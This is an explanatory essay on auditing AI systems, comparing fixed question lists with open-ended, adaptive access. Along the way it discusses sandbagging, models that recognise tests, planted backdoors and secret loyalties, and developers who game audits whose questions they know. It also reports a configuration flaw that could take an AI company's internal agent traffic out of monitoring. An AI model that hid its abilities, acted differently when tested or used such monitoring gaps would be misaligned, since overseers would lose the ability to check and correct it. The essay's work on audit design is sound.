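# Auditing AI with questions fixed in advance, compared with open-ended access

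## Fixed questions and open-ended access: what an audit can involve

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system by someone other than its developer, either to find failures or to check the developer's claims. Audits vary in how much of the system the auditor may see, who chooses the questions, and when they are chosen. Suppose a company lets an outside auditor send 1,000 prompts to a chatbot before its release, with the prompts and marking scheme agreed in advance. Prompt 12 asks for the usual dose of a common painkiller. The chatbot gives the right dose but also recommends one brand. The marking scheme covers only the dose, so the auditor records a correct answer and moves on. A second auditor may also send the chatbot 1,000 prompts, but she chooses them as she goes. She notices the brand recommendation, rewrites the question twenty ways, and finds that the brand appears whenever the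 user mentions a child. She spends the rest of the day finding out what else the chatbot promotes.

The first auditor uses closed questions, which are tests whose content, and usually whose pass rule, the parties settle before the audit begins. The second has open-ended access, so she may choose new tests during the audit based on earlier answers. This makes her audit adaptive. She has found something that the list would have missed, but she cannot say how the chatbot compares with last year's version. An auditor who gave both versions the same list could make that comparison.

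*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true (such as a claim about how much computing power went into training), from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system more broadly. Verification can require open-ended access, even though closed questions seem the natural tool for it. For example, to check the claim "Our filters stop requests for weapons advice", an auditor has to look for a request that gets through.

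### Scope, items and pass rule

An agreement made before an audit can fix the scope, the test items and the pass rule. The scope is which model, risks and parts of the company the auditor may ask about. The test items are the particular prompts, images, files or experiments. The pass rule, such as "at least 95 per cent correct", turns the results into a verdict.

The parties to an audit may fix its scope, its test items or its pass rule and leave the rest open. Bank inspectors from the European Central Bank work to a predefined scope and timeline, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out, but they also get read-only access to the inspected bank's relevant systems, which presumably gives them considerable choice about where to look. A company that runs a public benchmark and announces a score of 71 per cent has fixed the items but not a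 pass rule if nobody said beforehand what score would be too low. A contract could fix only the pass rule, for example that the model fails if the auditor can get working instructions for a nerve agent out of it with any prompt.

Fixing the scope limits discovery most, because auditors cannot find a failure in a part of the system that the agreement excludes, however well they choose the items. If the list of items is fixed, a developer who knows it can adjust the model until it passes, even if the underlying fault remains. The case for fixing the pass rule early is much stronger, because it stops either side from choosing the standard after seeing the results. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could decline into a "checkbox exercise". They would standardise the process but let auditors choose their methods, define the metrics and adjust the scope as issues emerge.

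### Depth of access

Audits also differ in how much of the system the auditor can access. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted them to AI. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes on a given input) and its gradients (which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result). Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, code, documents, logs and staff.

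Papers use "white-box" and "grey-box" differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary fine-tuning under grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the access of a company that deploys someone else's model and holds the logs and prompts but none of the internals. It is clearer to name fine-tuning access separately, as permission to train a copy of the model further and test the result.

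An auditor's depth of access to a model doesn't determine how freely the auditor can question it. Anyone with a chatbot account can ask nearly anything, but has the shallowest access there is. The reverse, deep access with less freedom, exists at least as a design. Casper and colleagues describe a "flexible query API" (an API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another). The auditor gets complete access to mock versions of the model and its data, writes tests against the mocks, and submits the tests for the developer to run on the real ones. Such a test could in principle read any activation in the real model. But the auditor has to write it before seeing how the real model behaves, and has to submit another test to follow up on a strange result. Over several rounds, the auditor can adapt the tests to earlier results, but only slowly.

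### Three closed forms and three open ones

The narrowest closed question is whether a stated property holds. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a funding agency that scores proposals with a confidential model. When an applicant appeals, an independent board needs to check that the agency ran that one evaluation as it claims, while the model and the scoring rubric stay secret. The board can rely on an attestation, here a hardware-signed statement of which program and data the machine ran. The hardware is often a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, can serve a similar purpose. Either way, the board learns nothing about whether the rubric makes sense. An attestation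 can also rest on somebody's word. For example, OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable ("frontier") models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same items and scores them the same way. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) gives the example of WILDS, a collection of tests that check whether a model still performs well on data from a different domain. The most demanding form of fixed-question audit is the formal certificate, a mathematical proof that a model has a stated property on every input in a defined set. A certificate for an image classifier might prove that the label for a given picture stays the same as long as each pixel changes by less than some small amount.

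Red-teaming, the most familiar form of open-ended audit, is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. It requires only black-box access. The red-teamer asks for something the model should refuse, reads the refusal, and rephrases the request. With access to gradients, an algorithm can run the search, and it often finds strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try.

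White-box probing looks for problems in a model's internals. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from another model's outputs or internals. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects a chatbot of pandering to its users' politics. If sample conversations show no pandering, the auditor has only failed to find it. If no probe can tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user has identified as conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt its answers to the user's politics. A successful probe is less conclusive, since a model may register a user's politics without pandering to them. Researchers commonly score probes by AUROC, which measures how well they distinguish two classes, with 0.5 being chance and 1.0 perfect.

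An auditor with fine-tuning access can also change the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but in several experiments cited by Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid that training almost entirely. The original model already had, in some form, any ability that the altered copy then shows.

These techniques are open-ended only when the auditor may decide what to try next. A red team that works from a script written in advance is running a benchmark, and so is an auditor who brings one finished probe with a fixed threshold.

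### Why overseers accept fixed questions

Developers most often object that an open-ended audit would reveal too much. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists studies in which outsiders with only ordinary API access worked out characteristics of a model, extracted training data or trained a cheaper imitation. Next-word probabilities can reveal details of the architecture. Evaluators on the premises may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the review, a risk that Charnock, Williams and colleagues take seriously. With a fixed list of questions, the company can work out in advance what each answer would disclose.

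Security is a related worry. Tlaie and Farrell warn that remote evaluations are open to theft and tampering, including by states. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has formed a taskforce on the problem, described in its *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Outsiders don't need a login if the developer runs an agreed batch of tests itself.

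Overseers have some reasons to fix the questions in advance. Auditors who adapt their questions to each model will ask different questions of different models, so a difference in the number of failures may reflect only the auditors' skill. A regulator who has to compare products, or the same product from year to year, needs the same questions each time. The audited company can also fairly ask to know the standard before it is judged. Courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues argue that a recognised audit gives a company something to show if harm follows. An open-ended audit can instead produce evidence that can be used against the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recall that a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's forensic report on its data breach.

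Open-ended access can also take more staff time and equipment than a benchmark, which a computer can run overnight. On-site evaluators may need vetting, company laptops, supervised rooms and engineers' time, and few organisations are qualified to do the work.

Auditors may sometimes have little choice about the terms of their access. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies growing more restrictive as competition increases. Casper and colleagues add that an audit may expose weak performance or careless management, which gives a developer a motive unrelated to secrecy for limiting access.

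These reasons do not all support the same restriction. Secrecy and security are reasons to control what information leaves the developer. A developer can at least partly address these concerns by letting the auditor run any analysis through an interface that never releases the weights, or by having the auditor work on site. Only comparability is a strong reason to fix the questions, and legal certainty is mostly a reason to fix the pass rule.

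### The argument over access

The idea that developers should grant controlled access to their models predates its use in auditing. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed it to prevent misuse, because anyone can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are published. Under his proposal, people use the model while it stays on the developer's servers, as OpenAI's customers already did with its language model GPT-3. The controls have to limit what people do with the model and stop them from modifying or reproducing it to escape those limits. Shevlane recognised that safety researchers would need more access than customers. He outlined one arrangement in which a researcher uploads a tool that analyses the model's internals, and the developer runs it and returns the result. This gives the researcher deep access, but each round answers only a question fixed in advance. He acknowledged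 the objection that the scheme concentrates power in the developers, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the terms.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what access researchers needed. They distinguished sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and "meta" access to information such as training data and earlier versions. They classified 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Only six of the papers had relied on an API alone, and five of those were evaluations. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, had done so. They concluded that basic sampling was enough for many evaluations of the day but might not be for later models. The count of papers is weak evidence of what evaluation requires, because researchers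 study what they have access to. The interviews are stronger evidence. Eight of the twelve researchers complained about missing information, sometimes including which model an API was serving. One author had explained a model's behaviour by a training method, then learned after publication that the developer had not used that method on the model.

Casper and colleagues took the stronger position that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. A model has far too many possible inputs to try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter, and those guesses affect the findings. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that none does. Gradients make the search far more efficient, at least for images, because they show how to change an input to bring the model closer to failing. Without gradients, an auditor has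 to estimate this from many queries. Black-box access also prevents the auditor from studying parts of a system separately, such as a filter and the model behind it. A poor audit may also do harm by creating unwarranted trust in the system.

Casper and colleagues' argument about search is hard to fault, but their own evidence limits it. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models came from running a white-box algorithm on an open model and trying the result on the closed one, which a black-box auditor can also do. Casper and colleagues also hope that looking inside a model can show that a failure is absent, but this depends on interpretability tools that they call imperfect. They complain that developers who know the tests can correct the model's answers on those tests alone. This problem comes from fixing the questions in advance, and a white-box audit with a published list of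 probes would have a similar one.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not say what that means in practice. By January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues had responded with a proposal for three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level below.

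| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training, the model's written reasoning, and the option of switching filters off | Minimal: for example the model's standing instructions and the topics left out of its training data | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, next-word probabilities and control over how the model picks words | Substantial: adds a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
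| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards any objective the auditor defines | Comprehensive: adds the make-up of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days |

Practice was well behind. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Time matters to the choice between fixed and open questions more than the table suggests. With three weeks or less, they observe, evaluators usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that went wrong. An auditor with every permission and five days will mostly run what she brought with her. (AL1 to AL3 are distinct from the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in the same month, which grade how much an auditor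 has to take on the company's word.)

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that there is still little agreement on how outsiders should assess frontier models, what the assessments should cover or who should see the results. The access levels also don't specify whether the auditor may choose the next question based on the last answer. Goyal and colleagues compared depth of access with the number of queries and the auditor's computing power, and found that the most valuable resource depends on the task. They did not vary whether the auditor could choose queries adaptively, but they say the same method could test this.

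### Eight kinds of failure

If the value of access depends on the task, it depends on which failures an auditor is trying to find. The simplest kind of failure is a *shortfall on a known measure*, where the system does worse than it should on something people already know how to test. Goyal and colleagues use one such measure, the fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups.

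*Substitution* means that the auditor tested something other than what users get. Goyal and colleagues simulate a version in which a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to some other input. Substitution can also happen innocently, when a developer keeps changing a model between the audit and the release.

A *failure nobody thought to ask about* is missing from the list because no one anticipated it. Casper and colleagues mention researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Once someone finds such a failure, it can go on the next list as a known measure.

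A *failure behind a rare trigger* differs in that an auditor may suspect it and still not find it. A trigger is an input feature that switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show. Deliberately planting one creates a backdoor. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates black-box tests as unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors.

A *hidden capability* is something a model can do but does not do in ordinary tests. Safety training may be suppressing it, the auditor may have prompted badly, or the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Behaviour that changes under test* is a wider category. It often depends on test awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under evaluation. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception in tests might have been partly due to the model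 recognising that it was being tested.

A model shows a *hidden aim or deception* when it works towards a goal it does not disclose, or states something it has the knowledge to recognise as false. *AI Integrity* covers "secret loyalties", in which a model covertly serves some person or group. Single lies are easier to define. In their experiments, Goyal and colleagues count a reply as a lie if the model misjudges a statement when instructed to deceive but otherwise judges it correctly. These categories overlap. For example, a backdoor planted to serve a secret loyalty belongs to at least two of them.

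The last kind is a *failure in the developer's own processes*, which can occur even when the model works perfectly. METR found one in 2026 while a member of its staff was working at Anthropic as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access like an employee's. Someone could change a single configuration setting and cause Anthropic's systems to misclassify the traffic of its internal AI agents, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

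## Theory: what questions fixed in advance can and cannot reveal

An audit that finds nothing wrong is hard to interpret, because the system may be sound or the questions may have missed the fault. If the auditor draws her test inputs at random, she can at least calculate how likely a miss was. Suppose the system fails on a fraction e of inputs. One random input misses the failure with probability 1 − e, and m independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − e)^m. The chance of meeting the failure at least once is therefore

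1 − (1 − e)^m.

If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in response to one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 9.5 per cent chance of catching the failure. An auditor would need about 30,000 random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when an auditor sees no failures. If the rate were above about 0.3 per cent, 1,000 random prompts would produce at least one failure with a probability of 95 per cent or more. So an auditor who sees none in 1,000 has a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.3 per cent, or roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. A service that answers ten million prompts a day could still fail 30,000 times a day within that bound.

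Both figures hold only if the test inputs resemble real use, because e is the failure rate among the inputs that the auditor draws from. If one test prompt in 10,000 concerns mixing medicines but one real prompt in 50 does, a clean pass on the test puts no useful limit on how often users will get bad advice about it. The inputs also have to be independent. A list of 1,000 prompts made by rewording 50 questions twenty times each gives much less evidence than 1,000 independent prompts. Many fixed lists are not random samples. An expert who writes prompts about the subjects that worry her may find a failure far sooner than the formula predicts, or never find it, but either way she cannot turn the result into a bound on failures in use.

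The formula does not depend on when the auditor chooses her inputs. A random list drawn a year ago is as good as one drawn today, provided that use of the AI has not changed and the developer has not seen the list.

### Lists that the developer can see

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how few answers a developer who knows the questions in advance has to change to pass an audit. Their auditor asks about 400 people, half from each of two groups, and measures fairness as the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. A company whose gap exceeds the limit by 0.01 needs to change only two of the 400 answers to pass. They also cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public ad library, then ran the same searches itself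 and deleted what came up.

Their remedy keeps the questions fixed but hides from the company which ones the auditor will check. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate questions, and the company commits to an answer for each. The auditor then collects the answers to a random subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of fetching entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. She also plants a few questions whose normal answers she already knows, perhaps from using the company's public service. If one of those answers has changed, she has caught the company cheating.

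In one of their examples, the candidate set has 2,000 questions, of which the auditor still uses 400, and she has five planted questions, each with an 80 per cent chance of going unrecognised. The company can be at least 95 per cent sure of passing if it changes about 220 answers, and by their formula the auditor then catches it about 37 per cent of the time. When the company knows the list and changes only two answers, she catches it 2 per cent of the time. This comparison is too favourable to the protocol, because the proof shows that 220 changes are enough but not whether fewer would be. A company content with an even chance of passing would need only about ten. Still, hiding the subset removes the easiest form of cheating, and the auditor learns no more about the model than she would from an ordinary test.

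### Failures that are rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how wrong an auditor can be about the harm a model will do in use. Some inputs are triggers, and the model behaves worse on them. They make up a fraction e of test inputs but a larger fraction d of inputs in use. L is the difference between the average harm on trigger inputs and on others, on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive evaluator, who draws m inputs at random from the test distribution and sees only the outputs, then has an average error of at least

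(d × L / 4) × (1 − e)^m

for either the unsafe model or a safe one that matches it everywhere except on the triggers.

The bound holds because, with probability (1 − e)^m, none of the m test inputs is a trigger. The auditor then sees the same outputs from the unsafe model as from the safe one, so she has to give both the same estimate, which cannot be close to both true rates of harm. Suppose triggers make up one test input in 10,000 and one real input in ten, and that the unsafe model does harm on every trigger and never otherwise. The true rate of harm is then zero for the safe model and 10 per cent for the unsafe one. After 1,000 queries, the auditor's average error for one of the two models is at least 2.3 percentage points, whatever statistical method she uses. After 30,000 queries, this minimum falls to about 0.1 points.

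Srivastava gives two everyday examples. A company tests a language model on text with very little abusive language, then releases it to users, some of whom write abusively all the time. A self-driving car is tested on few snowy days, and its buyer lives where it always snows. Both examples are realistic, and neither requires a dishonest developer. But both assume an auditor who only draws inputs from the test distribution. An auditor who can choose her own inputs can test the car in snow as soon as she thinks to do so.

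### Failures without a pattern

Srivastava's second bound covers an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers. It assumes that triggers are scattered at random, with each possible input having the same independent chance e of being one. Until the auditor hits a trigger, every answer is the one a safe model would give, so she learns nothing about where to look next. Each new query therefore has the same chance e of being a trigger, however she chooses it, and her chance of hitting one in m queries is at most m × e. For 1,000 queries and triggers at one in 10,000, that limit is 10 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for random testing, so adapting her queries gains her essentially nothing.

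Triggers with no pattern are, on average, as rare in real use as in the audit, since users cannot find them any better than the auditor can. The bound on the auditor's error is therefore small, (e × L / 4) × (1 − m × e), or about two thousandths of a percentage point in the example. For a trigger to be common in use but impossible for the auditor to find, somebody must know where the triggers are. Srivastava proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever deploys a model can use secret information to make a harmful behaviour common in use while no auditor with realistic computing power can find it through queries.

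The first two bounds assume that the model's outputs on all other inputs are identical to a safe model's, and so give no hint of the hidden behaviour. Srivastava says that these are worst cases and that the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. Most accidental failures probably leave hints. A chatbot that gives bad advice about one pair of medicines is likely to be unreliable on similar pairs, and an auditor who notices can investigate further. The assumptions fit a deliberately planted backdoor much better. If the trigger is a long password, most near misses may have no effect, so the auditor can only guess. A model that recognises tests poses a different problem, because the auditor's inputs then differ from real ones in a way that she may not be able to remove.

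Srivastava also proposes a way out through white-box access. The auditor trains a probe that reads from the model's internals whether an input is a trigger. The probe's quality, g, is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1, so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To estimate the harm in use to within a margin r, with a probability of at most h of being further off, Srivastava's theorem calls for

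(18 / (g² × r²)) × ln(12 / h)

samples. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input has a quality of 0.8. With a margin of 5 percentage points and a 5 per cent risk of a larger error, the formula gives about 62,000 samples from use and as many from the test distribution. The frequency of triggers has dropped out, which is why Srivastava says that probing bypasses the black-box barrier.

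This theorem is much weaker support for white-box access than it first appears. It assumes that the auditor has a random sample of inputs from actual use, which the passive evaluator did not have. With such a sample and some way to score the model's answers, the auditor could ignore the internals and get the same accuracy by averaging the harm over about 740 inputs. The theorem's advantage therefore comes from the inputs, which an auditor could get from a company's logs. The auditor must also know how often the probe errs, and measuring that requires examples of the triggers she is looking for. The proof also has an algebraic error. Its correction for the probe's errors gives the harm on triggers multiplied by their frequency, instead of the harm alone, so the constant 18 is not proved. Probes may still be valuable when harm takes a lot of work to score, or when a hidden behaviour leaves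 traces in the model's internals on ordinary inputs, but showing this requires experiments that vary the auditor's access.

### When failures cluster

Triggers with no pattern are the worst case for an adaptive auditor because she can't use one answer to predict the next. Adaptive testing helps when failures come in clusters, because an auditor who finds one failure is then more likely to find others nearby.

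Suppose a chatbot's work divides into 100 equally common topics. It answers wrongly 1 per cent of the time on 99 of them and 30 per cent of the time on the other, say pension rules. Its overall error rate is then about 1.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, a difference that few benchmarks would detect. An auditor who asks two questions on each topic has a 51 per cent chance (1 − 0.7²) of seeing at least one error on pensions. But she should also expect about two errors among the other 198 questions, and a single error on pensions would look no different from those. Two errors on pensions would stand out, but the chance of that is only 9 per cent.

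She needs to follow up with 20 more questions on each topic that produced an error. She can expect about six more errors on pensions and usually none on an ordinary topic. If she counts a topic as bad when at least three of the 20 answers are wrong, she will detect the pension problem 96 per cent of the time and wrongly flag an ordinary topic about once in a thousand. This takes about 250 questions in total. An auditor with a fixed list would need 2,000 to ask 20 questions on every topic.

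The fixed list is more thorough, however. The adaptive auditor misses the problem with pensions in the 49 per cent of cases where the system happens to answer her first two questions about them correctly. If she starts with eight questions per topic, she finds the problem about 91 per cent of the time, using about 970 questions in total. That is still about half as many as the fixed list requires, but the saving shrinks as she seeks more certainty. The saving also depends on how she divides the questions into topics. If the errors occur only for people who have worked in two countries, and are spread across pensions, tax and health insurance, she will not see the cluster when she compares topics.

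### Betting against the model

An auditor who follows up on failures, looking where she expects trouble and stopping when she has found enough, can make a good model look bad. Ordinary significance tests assume that she fixed the sampling method and the number of questions beforehand. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a test that remains valid when she chooses both as she goes.

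The audit tests two opposed hypotheses. The first is that the model has no failure mode, meaning that every group of inputs above a certain size meets a required pass rate. The second, the auditor's, is that her strategy will lead her, within a set budget of questions, to groups that fall below that rate, and that she will stay on such groups from then on. Evidence against the first hypothesis points to a fault, while evidence against the second means that the model has passed this particular audit. Both hypotheses can be false, because the model may have a fault that the auditor's strategy does not find.

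To test the hypothesis that the model meets the standard, the auditor bets against it, starting with a stake of 1. Before each question she chooses a group of inputs. After seeing the result, she multiplies her stake by the probability of that result if the model is faulty, divided by its probability if the model just meets the standard. If the required pass rate is 0.9 and she bets that the true rate is 0.7, a failure multiplies her stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, so three failures in a row raise it from 1 to 27. A pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

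If the model passes 90 per cent of the time, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 3 plus 0.9 × 0.78 comes to 1. She then can't expect a profit, whichever groups she chooses and whenever she stops. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching 20 times her original stake is therefore at most 1 in 20. This means she can reject the hypothesis of a 90 per cent pass rate as soon as she reaches 20 times her stake, with at most a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a sound model, even if she checks her winnings after every question. If she bets on a group with a true pass rate of 0.7, like the pension questions, she will reach that threshold after about 20 questions on average.

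An auditor who starts betting while she is still exploring will lose nearly all her stake before she finds anything, since ten passes in a row cut it to 0.08. Zhou and colleagues split the stake among many possible starting points, so that she bets some of it only after she has found something. But with 250 equal shares, a single share has to grow 5,000-fold, which takes roughly 55 questions on the bad group instead of 20. The auditor can also estimate the failure rate as she goes and adjust her bets to match.

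Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 448 graduate-level science questions, to which they assigned made-up accuracies. Biology and physics always met the required 85 per cent. Chemistry fell short by a small, medium or large amount in three versions and met the standard in a fourth. The adaptive auditor was a set of small neural networks that learned from each scored answer which questions the model was likely to get wrong. The researchers compared it with an auditor that sampled evenly across known groups and another that learned where to look from 30 extra questions and then stopped learning. Each could use up to 250 questions, and the researchers repeated every setting 100 times. The adaptive auditor detected the failures substantially more often than the other two, which frequently passed models that had a failure. An auditor given the failure's location from the start typically needed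 15 to 25 questions.

The simulation supports the argument about clusters, but it was built around a cluster, since chemistry supplies 187 of the 448 questions. The comparison also seems to disadvantage the auditor who sampled evenly, because the betting test pooled her answers across all subjects, so good results in physics offset bad ones in chemistry. An auditor who planned a separate test for each subject in advance would probably have done better, if she knew the subjects were the right groups.

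Their second experiment used real errors. A hospital's language-model system extracted 28 kinds of social information from clinical notes, such as housing problems and substance use. It agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 per cent for deciding which patients were high priority to 100 per cent for the date of last substance use. Eleven of the 28 categories fell below the threshold of 83 per cent. In this system, failures clustered in particular categories, and the average score concealed them. The adaptive auditor came to sample the weak categories most, without being told how accurate each one was.

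A pass under this scheme does not by itself show that the model meets the standard for every group. After the budget runs out, the auditor places the opposite bet, that the groups she is now choosing meet the standard. If the required rate is 0.9 and she bets on 0.97, forty passing results in a row are enough for the model to pass. This rejects only the claim that every group she chose after the budget ran out was failing. An auditor who misses the failing groups will easily get those forty results. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies that the model is sound overall only if the auditor's strategy would eventually settle on a failing group whenever one exists, and then only as the budget grows without limit. They also prove that no valid test can do better than chance at passing a model before the budget runs out, since the auditor might still find the failure with her last few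 questions.

Random sampling can also meet the condition on strategy if the auditor uses the results to estimate where the model is weak. In the long run, an auditor who samples at random can reach the same verdict as an adaptive one. The adaptive auditor reaches it sooner, which matters when a doctor has to mark each answer.

### How many rounds of questions

Computer scientists have studied the value of follow-up questions in a more abstract setting called property testing. A tester looks at a few entries of a very large object, such as a network or a table, and must decide, correctly at least two times in three, whether the object has some property or is far from having it. A non-adaptive tester chooses all the entries in advance, while an adaptive tester can choose each entry after seeing the previous ones.

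Adaptivity can reduce the number of questions a tester needs, but only up to a limit. If every answer is yes or no, a tester can replace ten adaptive questions with a fixed list of every question she might have asked. The list would have one first question, two possible second questions, four possible third ones and so on, for a total of 1,023. Replacing twenty adaptive questions would take just over a million. For a chatbot, which can answer with any paragraph of text, the equivalent list would be impossibly long.

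How much of this potential saving is achievable depends on the property. Canonne and Gur (2017) review earlier results in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*. For some properties with a simple algebraic structure, adaptivity does not help. For networks stored as a full table of who links to whom, a fixed list needs at most about the square of the number of questions that an adaptive tester needs. For networks in which each point has only a few links, the gap between fixed and adaptive questioning can grow without limit as the network gets larger.

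Testing for triangles, groups of three points that all link to one another, shows why. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a large network of this second kind contains many triangles. With one round of follow-up, she can pick some points at random, ask for their neighbours, and then ask whether those neighbours link to each other. The number of questions she needs does not depend on the size of the network. With a fixed list, she cannot ask about the neighbours because she does not yet know who they are. She has to hope that her random points are connected, so the list must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the network's size, which is on the order of 1,000 questions for a million points.

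Canonne and Gur prove that for every number of rounds k, up to a limit that grows with the size of the object, there is a property that a tester can check with roughly k questions if she has k rounds of follow-up. With one round fewer, she needs a number of questions proportional to the object's size. In their example, each entry in a long list gives the position of another, and the tester has to follow these positions for k steps and check whether the final number is even. They concede that this property is contrived. For a more natural property, the absence of longer loops in a network, they prove a weaker version in which losing one round raises the number of questions needed from a constant to at least the square root of the network's size.

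Nobody has shown that the failures of language models have this structure, so an auditor can't use the theorems to decide how many rounds to ask for. The theorems do show that having a few rounds instead of none can make a large difference, and that giving up even one round can greatly increase the number of questions a tester needs. This matters for arrangements such as the "flexible query API" of Casper and colleagues, in which the auditor submits batches of tests for the developer to run. An investigation of a company's systems may also resemble the treasure hunt, with a log entry leading to a configuration file and the file leading to an engineer. Canonne and Gur point out that fewer rounds also have a practical advantage, because the tester can run all the questions in a round at the same time.

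### Records, queries and code

Some auditors cannot query the system and must work from records of its past decisions. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares four levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive five years. The program gives each patient a probability of survival. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes simulated from those probabilities. A patient given a 70 per cent chance of survival, for example, survives in 70 per cent of simulations. The program passes if the board's tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from the simulated ones by more than a small permitted margin.

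At the lowest level, the board sees only the files and outcomes. At the second, which Dwork and colleagues call sample access, it also sees the probability the program assigned to each patient. With oracle access, it can run the program on any patient, including ones not in the files, for example to see how the probability changes when one detail does. With code access, it can read the program's code.

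Dwork and colleagues prove a gap between sample access and oracle access. If the board has only sample access, a fairly simple program can always satisfy it. The program's size needs to grow only in proportion to the size of the board's tests and the inverse square of the permitted margin, however complicated the disease is, so the program can pass while misrepresenting the disease. With oracle access, in some cases no comparably simple program can pass, even though the board's tests are still quick to run. The proof relies on an assumption about how hard it is to count groups of mutually linked points in a network.

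The proof works because the board can check the program's answers against each other. In the cases that Dwork and colleagues construct, the right answer to a hard question follows from the answers to several easier ones. The board could not work out the hard answer alone, but it can ask the program the easier questions, combine the answers and see whether the result matches the program's answer to the hard one. Historical records rarely contain exactly the questions needed for this check. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction programs, for example in criminal courts, should at least be able to query the programs.

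The theorem concerns worst cases and programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes, and it does not compare fixed queries with adaptive ones. But the useful queries depend on which patient the board is examining, so a list written before anyone had seen the files would be much less powerful. Srivastava likens the passive, adaptive and white-box evaluators to sample, oracle and code access. The parallel is loose, since the passive evaluator can at least run the model on fresh inputs.

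### When choosing queries beats random sampling

Even an auditor free to choose any queries may do no better than one who picks them at random. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that answers an auditor honestly and then replaces its model. The new model must give the same answers to the questions already asked, in case the auditor repeats them, but its other answers can be anything. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses. She wants to choose her questions so that no permitted replacement can have a very different fairness gap.

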